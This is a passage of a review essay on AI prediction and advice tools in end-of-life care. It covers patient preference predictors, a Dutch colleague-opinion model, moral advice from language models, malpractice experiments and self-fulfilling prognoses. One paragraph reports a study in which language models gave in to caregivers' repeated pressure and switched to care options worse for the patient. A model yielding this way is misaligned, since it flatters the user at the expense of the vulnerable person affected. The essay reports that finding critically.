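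## When the machine answers the moral question itself

Some newer systems address the treatment decision itself, not just the patient's likely outcome. A preference predictor estimates what the patient would have chosen, a Dutch system displays what intensive care doctors would probably do, and language models give ethical advice in prose. Limited evidence weakly suggests that people are warier of a machine's moral advice than of its forecasts, although we might expect them to defer more to systems that leave them less of the moral question to answer. But nearly all of this evidence comes from people rating or discussing such systems, not from decisions about patients.

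### Predicting what a patient would choose

The Patient Preference Predictor that Rid and Wendler proposed in 2014 is a statistical model of a population. As Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues explain in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024), researchers would ask a large, representative sample of people what treatment they would want in various hypothetical situations, and would record characteristics such as age, gender and insurance status. They would then use correlations between these characteristics and the answers to estimate what a patient with similar characteristics would want.

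Earp and colleagues give the example of a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state six months after a cardiac arrest. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. A population model might predict that most young women with her background would refuse it. She could be an exception, but the population data would not show that.

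Their personalised version, the P4, would be a language model fine-tuned, or trained further, on text by or about her. Developers could give her health records more influence than her shopping history by repeating the training on them more often. The model would estimate her likely choice, how strongly she would hold to it, and how much she would want her family involved.

The best-tested predictor so far is closer to Rid and Wendler's idea. In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, Starke and colleagues (2025) used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographic details, another used information likely to be in a health record, and the third added more detailed information about the person's preferences. The researchers repeatedly trained the models on four-fifths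 of the data and tested them on the rest. Accuracy reached 70.6%, and all three models predicted participants' preferences better than their partners did.

Howard and colleagues report in *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* that studies have found human surrogates to be 54% to 68% accurate, where guessing would score 50%. Ahmad (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making*, also reports that even close relatives rarely exceed 68%. The difference between 68% and 70.6% means little by itself, because the studies asked different people about different treatments. The comparison with partners is better evidence, because both were predicting the same people's answers. Even so, accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how common each answer was. If 65% of people wanted resuscitation, a program that predicted "yes" for everyone would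 be 65% accurate, but a family would learn nothing from it about their relative.

A small study in Singapore came closer to a personalised language model. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) asked 15 people to train an AI agent as their proxy. The participants then said whether they would want resuscitation in five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of an illness, with relatives in conflict. They and their agents agreed on 65 of 75 decisions (86.7%). This is encouraging, but many people would accept resuscitation during a treatable infection and refuse it in their last weeks, so a fixed rule might also have scored well. Agreement may also overstate accuracy, because it rises if people go along with the agent's answer.

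*P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, from the National University of Singapore, describes an extension of this prototype that learns from a series of dilemmas how a person trades off longevity, comfort, independence and the burden on others. It also shows which of these values led to each recommendation. Seeing this could make people less likely to defer. A daughter who sees that a recommendation to stop treatment depends on her father's love of independence can ask whether he cared about it that much.

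Personalisation may be harder than the Singapore figure suggests. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), giving language models 20 of a person's earlier choices about which patient should receive a kidney hardly helped them predict that person's further choices. A small neural network fitted to the same choices was up to 82% accurate, so they did contain useful information about the person, and fine-tuning might extract more of it than prompting does. Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, in *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, note that language models had predicted average patient choices with about 70% accuracy, but that it was unclear whether they could predict how individuals differ. A model that is good only at predicting averages would fail for unusual patients, for whom a relative's knowledge matters most.

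*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues that personalised predictors face the dilemma in its title. A predictor seems unnecessary if the patient wrote plainly about ventilators, because his relatives can read what he wrote, and unhelpful if he wrote only about football and holidays, because it is unclear what a model could learn from that about ventilators. There are probably cases in between, since thousands of emails may contain a few telling remarks that no relative has time to find. But software could find those remarks and show them to the family without predicting anything, leaving the family to judge what they meant.

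### Checking a prediction when the patient cannot answer

All these accuracy figures come from people who could answer for themselves. In their 2026 reply to critics, Earp and colleagues suggest also studying people who are close to losing the capacity to decide. Researchers would make predictions from earlier data and compare them with what the patients say shortly before losing capacity and, if they recover, afterwards. Earp and colleagues accept that this would not settle the matter. Weeks in intensive care may change someone's mind, so their answer after recovery may differ from the one they would have given before.

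This check is also more likely to reveal unwanted treatment than unwanted withdrawal of treatment. If the model predicts that a patient would want treatment and the patient recovers, the patient may be able to say that it was wrong. If the model predicts refusal and the team withdraws the ventilator, the patient will probably die and nobody can ask. Staff might therefore conclude that the model predicts a wish for treatment too often, even if it actually predicts refusal too often.

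A model could accurately predict what healthy people say they would want and still be wrong about what they would want once disabled. Benzinger, Epping and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, surveyed 400 German doctors, one of whom feared discrimination against disabled people. This doctor wrote that many healthy people cannot imagine living with a disability, while people who have one often report a good quality of life and want every treatment. A model might correctly predict that a healthy man would refuse to live in a wheelchair, although he would have changed his mind after six months in one. Ahmad calls the use of outdated values the "frozen self" error. A relative can make the same mistake, but may also remember how the patient adapted to an earlier illness.

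### What surrogates and doctors say they would do

Howard and colleagues interviewed 26 surrogates who had each made at least one medical decision for an incapacitated adult in the previous three years. Most liked the idea of a preference predictor, provided that it improved accuracy, and 24 thought the surrogate should decide whether to use it. One called it a "road map" and stressed that it would not make the decision. Another liked the idea of an objective starting point for such a subjective decision. One enthusiast worried that requiring its use could "computerize the decision".

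The abstract of *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* says that all five people who rejected the predictor did so because they focused on the patient's best interests, but the results section gives more varied reasons. Two thought surrogates should choose what was medically best, one doubted that anyone could enter accurate information for a patient with no close relatives, and one feared that the algorithm would discriminate. Some supporters would recommend the tool to others but not use it themselves, because they felt they already knew what the patient wanted. Surrogates are often wrong about this, so some who would skip the tool may be among those who most need it.

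These answers suggest that surrogates would treat the prediction as advice. But a hospital could give them the final say and still encourage them to defer. Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, list the three roles that Rid and Wendler envisaged for their predictor:

- a discussion aid for clinicians and surrogates;
- a weak default, which the team follows unless the surrogate objects;
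- a strong default, which the team follows unless there are compelling reasons to think it conflicts with the patient's values.

Howard and colleagues suggest something like the weak default, partly because it might relieve surrogates who are unsure. It would keep the surrogate formally in charge, as nearly all the interviewees wanted. But a daughter who has no idea what her father would choose might not object, and his care would then follow the prediction. If the prediction were offered as a discussion aid instead, somebody would still have to decide.

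In a survey, Benzinger and colleagues asked German doctors to imagine a program in their hospital's information system that predicted the wishes of patients who could not express them. The doctors were hesitant about preference prediction but did not reject it, and they thought more highly of human ethics consultants. In written comments, 122 mentioned faster decisions as a benefit and 88 mentioned objectivity. The most common fear, from 146 doctors, was that decisions would become less human. Another 55 feared over-reliance, especially by inexperienced colleagues, and one worried that a doctor using the program "ceases to think for themselves".

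If strain makes people hand moral decisions to machines, doctors who find such decisions stressful should like the tool more. They did, but the correlation was only 0.10, which corresponds to about 1% of the variation in how much doctors liked it. This is weak evidence against the theory, because a doctor filling in a questionnaire is not under that strain.

Neither study shows what people would do if given a prediction. The closest evidence from real families is the previous section's trial of a decision website, where many surrogates favoured more aggressive treatment than their own answers about the patient supported. Families might give more weight to a model trained on years of the patient's emails than to that website's short questionnaire. Still, the result fits the interviews better than it fits the fear that families will accept whatever the computer suggests.

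### What colleagues would do

A team in Amsterdam built a system that predicts what other doctors would decide (Thoral, de Metz and colleagues, 2026, *Behaviour artificial intelligence technology to support the decision-making process*). The researchers invited 75 intensive care specialists and trainees at two hospitals to judge 25 hypothetical patients. For each patient, the 36 who finished chose whether to continue life-sustaining treatment, continue it for a one-week trial, or withdraw it. The cases varied in 12 respects, including age, frailty, suffering, expected disability and whether the patient or family would find that disability acceptable.

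The researchers then fitted a statistical model to the 900 choices. Each feature of a patient adds to or subtracts from a score C for continuing and a score T for a one-week trial, while withdrawal has a fixed score of zero. The predicted share of doctors who would continue is

P(continue) = e^C / (e^C + e^T + 1).

A doctor enters a real patient's details and sees the predicted percentage of colleagues who would continue treatment, which is 9% in the published example. The screen also colours each feature green if it favours continuing and red if it favours withdrawal, with a stronger colour for a larger effect.

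The published coefficients are enough to calculate what the system would display. The example patient is somewhat frail, is not improving, has limited suffering and had a life expectancy of more than five years before this illness. The doctors expect a few more weeks in intensive care, then mild heart problems and moderate lung and neurological problems. The table varies only the patient's age and the patient's or family's view of the likely disability.

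| Age | Likely disability | Continue | One-week trial | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | Possibly acceptable | 56% | 35% | 9% |
| 70 | Most likely unacceptable | 13% | 32% | 55% |
| 40 | Most likely unacceptable | 66% | 27% | 7% |

The patient's values matter a great deal, but age can outweigh them. The model predicts that more doctors would continue treating a 40-year-old who would probably find the disability unacceptable than a 70-year-old who might accept it. The doctors may have made a factual judgement that younger patients recover or adapt better, and perhaps also a moral judgement that it is worse to give up on a younger person. The coefficient for age combines the two, so a doctor looking at the screen cannot tell how much of the effect is moral. The figures for the younger patient are rough because the model assumes that each 15-year step has the same effect, and Thoral and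 colleagues found signs that it does not.

None of the 36 doctors has seen the patient, although the percentages look like poll results. The percentages are also less certain than they look. The published measures of fit imply that the model typically gave a probability of about 45% to the option a doctor chose, compared with 33% for guessing among three options. The doctors' choices therefore varied considerably in ways that the 12 features did not explain.

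Even an accurate percentage would give the doctor no new information about the patient, only about how other doctors would weigh the same facts. A survival forecast can give a doctor new information about the patient's chances, but this system uses only what the doctor has just typed in. If a doctor who was going to continue treatment sees the 9% and changes course, the doctor has either reconsidered how to weigh those facts or deferred to the majority.

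Reconsidering could be good. A doctor who learns that most colleagues disagree has reason to check for an oversight, and a patient's survival should not depend on who is on duty. The percentage may also matter legally in some countries, since the professional standard often determines whether treatment counts as futile. These are sensible reasons to report what colleagues would do, but the percentage can also put pressure on a doctor who has already thought carefully about the decision, and the red and green colours make the screen look less neutral.

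Thoral and colleagues acknowledge that the system could reinforce majority opinions, but they think that showing a percentage rather than a recommendation partly reduces this risk. The percentage does show that some colleagues disagree, but doctors may find it harder to disregard a screen showing that 91% of colleagues would not continue than a plain recommendation from software. The study did not test how doctors respond to the percentages. Thoral and colleagues also point out that the general public chose withdrawal more often than doctors and nurses did in similar experiments, so colleagues' choices are a poor guide to what a patient would choose.

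### Ethical advice in prose

Language models can give a reasoned opinion on almost any dilemma. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) compared GPT-4's advice with that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes *The New York Times*'s ethics column. They had GPT-4 answer 20 dilemmas from the column's readers in Appiah's style. In a pilot study, participants who did not know the sources preferred GPT-4's advice 57% of the time. The group of academics and clergy chose it 55.5% of the time, but that group was too small to show a clear preference.

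The main experiment divided 642 people into three groups.

| What participants saw | Question | Chose AI |
|---|---|---|
| Only the dilemma | Whose advice would you prefer? | 27.4% |
| Both answers, with their sources | Which answer is more useful? | 46.8% |
| Both answers, without their sources | Which answer is more useful? | 53.7% |

The rise from 27.4% to 46.8% may mean that reading good advice overcame people's reluctance, but the question also changed, as Meincke and colleagues acknowledge. Someone might find an AI's answer more useful and still prefer to consult a person. The last two groups are easier to compare because only the labels differed. Naming the sources reduced the share who chose the AI by about seven percentage points.

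The label had the opposite effect in the experiment with palliative care staff, who gave a survival estimate more weight if they thought it came from an algorithm. Perhaps people trust machines more on facts than on morals. But the staff had heard that the algorithm was validated, while Meincke and colleagues' participants were members of the public comparing an AI with a distinguished philosopher. An experiment that gave the same people both factual and moral advice would be much more informative.

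The study also measured preferences between pieces of advice, not deference. Participants did not first say what they would do, so we cannot tell whether either answer changed their minds. On four dilemmas where Appiah gave clear instructions and the AI was more abstract, people favoured the AI less after reading its answer, which hints that the form of the advice matters. Those dilemmas, such as whether to move someone's unattended beach gear, were also less emotional than the rest, so it is hard to know whether a family deciding about a ventilator would want a clear verdict too.

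In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) showed 1,502 US adults a conversation in which a woman asked whether to freeze her eggs. Participants believed the advice came from a human nurse, an "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. It was neutral or slanted towards conservative or liberal values, and the conservative version favoured starting a family and conceiving naturally. People found the human nurse's advice more credible than the AI's, and the conservative version less credible than the others. Source and slant each accounted for about 2% of the variation in credibility, and the slant had much the same effect for all three sources.

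Many participants did not recognise the slant as political, and the median answer for all three versions was that the advice was not politically biased. A family might likewise absorb the values behind medical advice without noticing them, whether the advice came from a person or a machine. However, participants were rating advice to a fictional woman, so their ratings do not show whether anyone would adopt those values in their own decisions.

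Landrum and colleagues also found that people sceptical of medicine rated the AI nurse as more competent than other participants did. The correlation was small (0.18), and sceptics did not rate its honesty or goodwill any higher. This only slightly supports the idea that relatives who distrust a medical team would trust a machine instead.

The values in a language model's advice can also change when its developer updates the model. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), researchers gave 12 leading language models 50 clinical cases in which values conflict, including one in which parents ask doctors to continue all life-sustaining treatment. Each model answered every case ten times. After testing a newer OpenAI model on the same cases in July 2026, the researchers concluded that a model's pattern of values is specific to its version. A hospital that installs an update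 could therefore change the moral advice its staff receive without anyone deciding to.

Language models sometimes change their advice under pressure from the user. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026) reports tests of models advising on the care of elderly people. When a caregiver kept pressing for an option that was worse for the patient, the models had switched by the fifth turn of the conversation in 44.7% of cases, compared with 15.2% when the caregiver's messages were neutral. The figures were almost the same when the patient pressed for the worse option. A daughter who argues with a model until it gives the answer she wants may then show that answer to her brother as an independent opinion.

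## Whether a prediction makes disagreement harder

A relative or doctor who thinks a prediction is wrong may still keep quiet, because they lack the evidence to contradict it or fear blame if they are mistaken. A prediction could add to this pressure in three ways. Courts might judge doctors more harshly for overruling a machine. Experiments support this worry about blame, but they found a modest effect and used an imaginary chemotherapy case. Withdrawing treatment might also destroy the evidence that would have shown an objector to be right. This loss follows from arithmetic, and studies of brain injury suggest that it happens in practice. Finally, families might have to prove more than before, though so far only argument supports this.

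### The burden of proof on families

The P4 is a proposed tool that would predict a patient's choices from the patient's own words and records. According to Earp and colleagues, Rahimzadeh objects that relatives who disagree with the tool may struggle to argue for their own view because they feel a greater burden of proof. Suppose a daughter says that her father would want to stay on the ventilator. Without a prediction, the doctors may simply ask her why she thinks so. If the tool gives an 80% chance that he would refuse, she also has to explain why the tool is wrong, perhaps without knowing how it calculated the figure.

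Relatives' best evidence is often the hardest to document. Blumenthal-Barby and colleagues describe a case in which the P4 predicts that a mother would want dialysis, but her children doubt that it will help. The children may have watched her quality of life decline before she entered hospital. Her posts do not show this, partly because she liked to appear happy to her friends. The children's knowledge is more recent than the posts and more relevant to the decision, but they have only their memories to support it when they dispute the P4's percentage.

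A sufficiently accurate tool would justify some extra burden. Suppose the father was equally likely to want treatment or refuse it. The daughter is right about such choices 68% of the time, the tool is right 70.6% of the time, like the Swiss model, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the odds that the tool is right are

(0.706 × 0.32) / (0.294 × 0.68) = 1.13,

which means a 53% chance. That would be a good reason to ask the daughter more questions, but not to presume that she is wrong. For a tool with 85% accuracy, the chance would be 73%.

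Earp and colleagues think about 85% accuracy might be possible, because language models built from interviews with 1,052 people predicted those people's answers to a general social survey well. But the 85% in that research was relative to how consistently people repeated their own answers two weeks later. If people repeated 80% of their answers, the models would have been right about 68% of the time, which is no better than a good surrogate. In the debate over the P4, Biller-Andorno and colleagues argued that a tool for questioning surrogates or settling their disputes should demonstrably outperform them. The evidence so far does not clearly show that the P4 would do so.

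Blumenthal-Barby and colleagues fear that a very accurate predictor could create a moral or legal duty to follow it, for surrogates as well as clinicians. The family could then no longer argue about what the patient would have chosen, or about whether the treatment was still doing her any good. This is a guess about how courts would treat a tool that exists only as early prototypes, and no ruling yet supports it.

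Doctors can already use a predicted outcome to overrule a family. Under the doctrine of futility, they need not provide treatment that they consider useless, and Christakis writes that in rare cases doctors have used it to withdraw life support over a family's objections. Calling treatment futile is a prediction, yet according to Christakis, people who reason about withdrawing life support often skip the questions of how anyone knows the patient will die and who has the authority to say so. A good model's prediction helps answer the first question, but it cannot settle who has the authority to decide.

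Earp and colleagues reply that families and clinicians often disagree already, and that both sides have to support their views with reasons. This is true, but Rahimzadeh's objection is that the tool would increase that burden. Earp and colleagues also say that families could decline to consider the prediction. That would protect a family that declined before anyone looked, but a doctor who has seen the figure cannot forget it. They add that if the patient is known to have wanted the tool, it should be used by default. This exception respects the patient, but it takes away the family's easiest way to avoid the prediction. Families have even less choice about mortality scores, which hospitals often calculate automatically and may not mention to them.

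Having to explain a disagreement might also help relatives notice when they are speaking for themselves and not for the patient. This seems plausible for a son used to arguing with professionals, but less so for someone like the woman in Ray and colleagues' interviews who kept quiet because she feared her husband would get worse care. How well relatives can justify a disagreement depends on their skill at arguing as well as their knowledge of the patient. Earp and colleagues accept that conflict with the tool could distress surrogates, and call for tests of this.

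No study has given surrogates a preference prediction and recorded whether they argued less. The closest evidence comes from the trial of a decision website in intensive care, where many surrogates did not follow the computer's suggestion. But they could change it on the website without first defending their choice to a group of doctors.

### Authority among staff

Some doctors see a prediction's power to discourage disagreement as an advantage. For *Physicians' perceptions of the value of prognostic models*, Hallen, Hootsmans and colleagues (2015) interviewed 17 senior doctors from five specialties at one large hospital about using prediction models near the end of life. The doctors thought the models would make them more confident in their forecasts, give those forecasts more authority, and help them persuade patients when there was little doubt about the prognosis or the treatment. The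 risks they saw included that the models could distress patients and make doctors overconfident.

A prediction affects which cases seem clear, so limiting persuasion to clear cases may be a weaker safeguard than it sounds. A doctor who was unsure before seeing a score of 10% may feel sure afterwards, and so feel entitled to press the family. Whether that is a mistake depends on how good the score is.

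Clinicians in acute neurology similarly said that models added credibility to their own assessments and gave less experienced colleagues a sense of "grounding", according to the review *Facilitators and Barriers of the Use of Prognostic Models*. A prediction could therefore make disagreement easier for people whose view it supports, even when they have less authority. For example, a junior doctor who thinks a consultant is too hopeful might speak up only with a score to support them. But a nurse who has noticed a patient's reflexes returning would find it harder to contradict a consultant if a bleak score supported the consultant's view.

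A prediction could decide the outcome where staff are evenly divided. In the Canadian survey that Graham describes, specialists split about equally over whether the same hypothetical patient would do badly, and 80% said they would be uncomfortable recommending withdrawal. A score that predicted a poor outcome would support the pessimists and might make recommending withdrawal less uncomfortable. If the score were accurate for such patients, that could be an improvement, since the specialists' forecasts contradicted each other.

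These conclusions are inferred from what clinicians say about models, and Hallen and colleagues report the persuasion of patients, not of other clinicians. The simulated cancer meetings in Denmark and Norway came closer to a real dispute. There, a high-risk label led many team members to doubt an operation until one surgeon objected loudly. Disagreement was still possible, but researchers would need to observe many more such meetings to learn how often nobody speaks up.

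### Blame for rejecting AI advice

Doctors interviewed about psychiatry for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* were wary of the legal risk when their own assessment did not match an AI recommendation. But one also thought that a psychiatrist who simply trusted the AI would be at fault if the patient died by suicide.

Legal scholars Price, Gerke and Cohen argued in 2019 that malpractice law discourages doctors from following unusual AI advice, because the law favours standard care and doctors who depart from it run a greater risk of liability. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested this argument in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), using a representative sample of US adults, who could serve as jurors.

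Each participant read one of four versions of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. Her hospital routinely used a system called Oncology-AI, which recommended either the standard chemotherapy dose or an unusual dose five times as large. The doctor either accepted the advice or rejected it and gave the other dose. In every version, the treatment harmed her. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. A higher rating meant less reason to hold the doctor liable.

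Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in the United States and extended it to Germany, mostly in 2023. They analysed answers from 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. They included doctors because German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts, whereas US juries usually weigh the testimony of experts hired by each side. The table shows the average ratings.

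| | Accepted standard advice | Rejected standard advice | Accepted unusual advice | Rejected unusual advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose the patient received | Standard | Unusual | Unusual | Standard |
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 3.87 | 5.09 | 4.55 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 4.74 | 5.16 | 5.03 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.73 | 4.80 | 4.94 |
| German doctors | 6.03 | 5.31 | about 6.1 | 5.79 |

The figure of about 6.1 comes from the published differences between groups. Participants in all four samples thought rejecting standard advice was less reasonable than accepting it. When the advice was unusual, participants in the three later samples rated accepting and rejecting it about equally reasonable, while the US adults in 2020 slightly favoured accepting it. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law does not necessarily deter doctors from using AI.

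A doctor who rejects an AI's recommendation of the standard dose also goes against usual practice, so the gap between the first two columns overstates the AI's influence. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose is more informative. Among US adults in 2023, the doctor who gave the standard dose scored 5.45 if the AI had recommended it and 5.03 if it had not. For the unusual dose, the scores were 5.16 and 4.74. Going against the AI lowered the doctor's score by 0.42 points with either dose.

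The penalty for going against the AI was less consistent in Germany. German doctors took off about 0.75 points for giving the unusual dose against the AI's advice, but only 0.24 for the standard dose, a difference that could be due to chance. German adults took off 0.30 points for the standard dose and almost nothing for the unusual one. In all three later samples, every version scored above the midpoint of the scale, so participants on average leaned towards excusing the doctor, even when the doctor had ignored both the AI and usual practice.

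The same comparison for US adults in 2020 gives a penalty of 1.22 points, about three times as large as in 2023. The pattern persisted but shrank, although Tacconelli and colleagues describe the original finding as stable over time. The drop is some evidence against Tobia and colleagues' prediction that the incentive to accept AI advice would grow as its use became more common, though the two experiments recruited people through different companies. In 2020, the researchers also excluded about a third of participants, mostly for failing comprehension checks, leaving 761 who had read about a doctor accepting the advice and 595 who had read about one rejecting it. The results held when they included everyone.

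Hindsight may explain part of the penalty. Participants knew that the patient had come to harm, so a doctor who rejected the machine's advice appeared to have ignored correct advice. People might blame a doctor just as much for ignoring a colleague who turned out to be right. Neither experiment included a human adviser for comparison, so the results show that rejecting advice can count against a doctor, but not that rejecting a machine's advice counts more than rejecting a person's.

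Choosing a chemotherapy dose also differs greatly from deciding whether to keep a patient on a ventilator. Oncology-AI recommended an action, whereas most mortality tools give only a forecast. The story had a clear standard treatment, but doctors often disagree about when to stop life-sustaining treatment. Real jurors would hear experts argue for each side, and many claims settle before trial. The experiments did not test whether fear of blame changes what doctors do.

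Both experiments made the harm equally visible whatever the doctor decided. In intensive care, when a doctor follows a bleak prediction and withdraws the ventilator, the patient's death appears to confirm the prediction, so the doctor is much less likely to face a complaint that it was wrong.

### How acting on a prediction hides its errors

Suppose a tool predicts that 100 patients will die, but it is wrong about 20 of them, who would survive if treatment continued. Doctors can't tell who those 20 are, and they withdraw treatment from 90 of the 100 patients, all of whom die. Two of the other ten survive.

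| | Patients | Would survive if treated | Actually survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors withdraw treatment | 90 | 18 | 0 |
| Doctors continue treatment | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 100 | 20 | 2 |

The hospital's records show 98 deaths, so the tool looks 98% accurate. If s is the share of patients who would survive with treatment and w is the share from whom doctors withdraw it, the tool's apparent accuracy is

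1 − s(1 − w).

If half the patients would have survived with treatment, the tool would be no better than a coin toss for this group, but it would still look 95% accurate. It would look 100% accurate if doctors withdrew treatment from everyone.

In this example, eighteen families would have been right to object but will never find out, because their relatives did not stay on treatment. An objection can be proved right only if treatment continues, and eight of the ten patients who stay on it die anyway. The tool will therefore appear to have been correct in 98 of 100 cases. The next daughter who objects may reasonably find that record convincing, as may a doctor who was thinking of supporting her.

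Two of the ten treated patients survive, which matches the true rate. But with so few patients, the 95% confidence interval for the survival rate runs from about 3% to 56%. Doctors also do not choose at random whom to keep treating. If they continue with the patients who show signs of recovery, that group's survival rate will make the outlook for everyone else seem better than it was.

Updating the tool could make matters worse. Suppose it had given these patients an accurate 20% chance of survival. The hospital would find that only 2% survived, conclude that the tool had overestimated survival, and recalibrate it to predict 2%. The next team would have even more reason to withdraw treatment.

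The example's 20% is close to the 26% estimated for cardiac arrest patients whose teams withdrew treatment early. Graham, who cites that estimate, also describes a loop of this kind for a test of whether the brain responds to nerve stimulation. Studies found that patients with no response tended to do badly, but doctors in many of those studies could withdraw treatment, so it is unclear how much of the link between no response and a bad outcome came from the injury. Doctors who know the studies may then recommend withdrawal when there is no response, which strengthens the link.

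Delaying the withdrawal of treatment can reveal that a forecast was wrong. The review *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments* mentions patients who survived and recovered well after their doctors had postponed withdrawal to allow for organ donation. These cases show that some hopeless forecasts are wrong, but not how many. Graham reports a more systematic result from 189 patients who arrived at hospital with the lowest possible score on the standard coma scale after a head injury. Such patients usually die, but 13% of this group had a good functional outcome six months later.

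A prediction can also be self-fulfilling without anyone deciding to stop treatment, if doctors respond to it by doing a little less each day. This may have happened in the British head injury study in which intensive care fell for patients with the worst predictions.

### Accurate models that do harm

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, prove that a model can harm patients while its measured performance stays the same or improves. In their example, a cancer centre wants to spare dying patients the side effects of radiotherapy. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows, and decides to treat only patients with a good forecast. Patients with fast-growing tumours have the worse forecast, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to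 it, so the centre has stopped treating the patients who benefited most.

Some invented figures show how this could escape notice. Suppose there are 100 patients with each kind of tumour. When the centre treated everyone, 60 of the slow-growing group and 40 of the fast-growing group survived six months. Radiotherapy makes no difference to the slow-growing group, but without it only 20 of the fast-growing group survive. Using the model to withhold radiotherapy from the fast-growing group therefore causes 20 more deaths within six months. It also widens the gap between the two groups' outcomes, so the model ranks patients better and its AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.71. Hospital staff who monitored only the AUROC would think the model had improved.

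Checking calibration would reveal a change, because the model predicted 40% survival for a group in which 20% now survive. But staff might take this as a reason to make the model more pessimistic, as in the life-support example. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model stays well calibrated after a hospital starts using it, it has either left treatment unchanged or changed it only for patients to whom the treatment made no difference. Such a model may be accurate, but its use has not improved any patient's outcome through better treatment.

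Conversely, if doctors use a model to find high-risk patients and treat them successfully, fewer of those patients die, and the model may look less accurate because it helped them. A hospital could then withdraw a useful tool. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore want hospitals to track changes in treatment and in patients' outcomes. The guidance they cite from US and European regulators focuses on predictive performance.

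Their results show that accurate models can do harm, but don't establish how often this happens. The proofs assume a single yes-or-no feature, such as a fast-growing tumour, and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one. Decisions about ventilators are more complicated, but the key similarity to the radiotherapy example is that doctors may withhold treatment from the patients with the worst forecasts.

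### What guidelines on brain injury recommend

Specialists in brain injury have started to account for this problem when they rate evidence. *Guidelines for Neuroprognostication in Critically Ill Adults with Status Epilepticus* (Madzar, Rajajee and colleagues, 2026) covers patients with prolonged seizures, many of whom die after doctors withdraw life-sustaining treatment. The guidelines rate a study as having a high risk of bias if its doctors were free to withdraw treatment and probably used the predictor under investigation in their forecasts. Studies from countries where law or culture limits withdrawal get a better rating, because more patients there survive long enough to prove a forecast wrong.

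Madzar and colleagues used 42 articles to assess nine clinical features, such as age and the cause of the seizures, and two prediction models. They found that none predicted death reliably enough to guide the counselling of surrogates. They deliberately set a high standard, because a factor can be statistically associated with death and still be too uncertain to justify ending a life. They acknowledge that clinicians use many of the unreliable predictors in practice.

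The guideline also sets out what doctors should say to surrogates. With a reliable predictor, a doctor may call an outcome "very likely" but should still acknowledge some uncertainty. With several moderately reliable predictors, the doctor may call it "likely" but should describe the uncertainty as "substantial". A doctor who uses a moderately reliable model should give its predicted probability and explain that it is only an estimate. This wording could make the forecast easier for families to question, because the doctor has already told them it is uncertain.

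These rules reduce the problem but don't remove it. A predictor can still count as reliable after one downgrade for risk of bias. For models, the guideline also relies partly on discrimination, and van Amsterdam and colleagues show that a model's discrimination can stay good even when the model does harm.

Guidelines for care after cardiac arrest are meant to limit how much a forecast determines treatment. Under the 2025 versions, according to *The neurological phoenix*, doctors should wait at least 72 hours before making a prognosis and discuss it separately from withdrawing treatment. Waiting allows time for signs that an early forecast would have been wrong. Separating the discussions also makes it easier for a family to accept the forecast and still disagree about what to do.

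The German study *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026) followed 101 patients at eight hospitals who were still in a coma three days after a cardiac arrest. It excluded anyone whose doctors withdrew treatment in the first four weeks, so its results show how patients can fare when doctors wait. A year later, 33 of the 101 had recovered well, including some with individual signs that had suggested a poor outcome. In the first week, for example, the pupil and corneal reflexes were absent in five of the 29 tested patients who went on to recover well.

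Combinations of signs predicted outcomes much better than single signs did. No patient with two or more unfavourable results in the first 14 days recovered well, so a family disputing a forecast based on one bad result would have had a much stronger case than a family disputing one based on several. But only 33 patients in the study recovered well, so the true false alarm rate could still have been as high as about 9%. The study also counted 25 survivors with serious disabilities as having "poor" outcomes, and some families might have disagreed.

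The study only partly avoids self-fulfilling predictions, because doctors and families saw the test results and could still withdraw treatment after four weeks. Goetze and colleagues also compared the 101 patients with 39 whose doctors had withdrawn treatment earlier. The 39 had test results at least as bad as those of the patients who did poorly, which suggests that few of them would have recovered well. But nobody can check this, because their treatment ended before they had a chance to recover.

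## Experiments that could measure deference at the bedside

Researchers can find out whether a prediction changes care by showing it to some doctors and hiding it from others. It is harder to show that they deferred, because a doctor who weighs the prediction sensibly may recommend the same treatment as one who simply adopts it. The Yale heart failure trial, for instance, randomised the display of a risk estimate, but its main results were deaths, readmissions and treatments, which cannot reveal whether doctors weighed the estimate or simply adopted it.

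### Measuring beliefs, values and actions separately

In the case of the unconscious man on a ventilator whose daughter decides for him, researchers could question the doctor and the daughter privately before either sees the tool's prediction, and again after the family meeting.

| Outcome | How to measure it | What a change could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | Ask for the chance that he will live at home again within six months | Factual deference or justified updating |
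| Decision threshold | Ask at what chance of recovery the person would stop treatment | Moral deference or reconsidered values |
| Plan | Ask privately what the person favours, and compare this with what they say in the meeting | A new gap between the two suggests social pressure |
| Treatment given | Check the records, including for care that staff withheld without a formal decision | All the routes combined |
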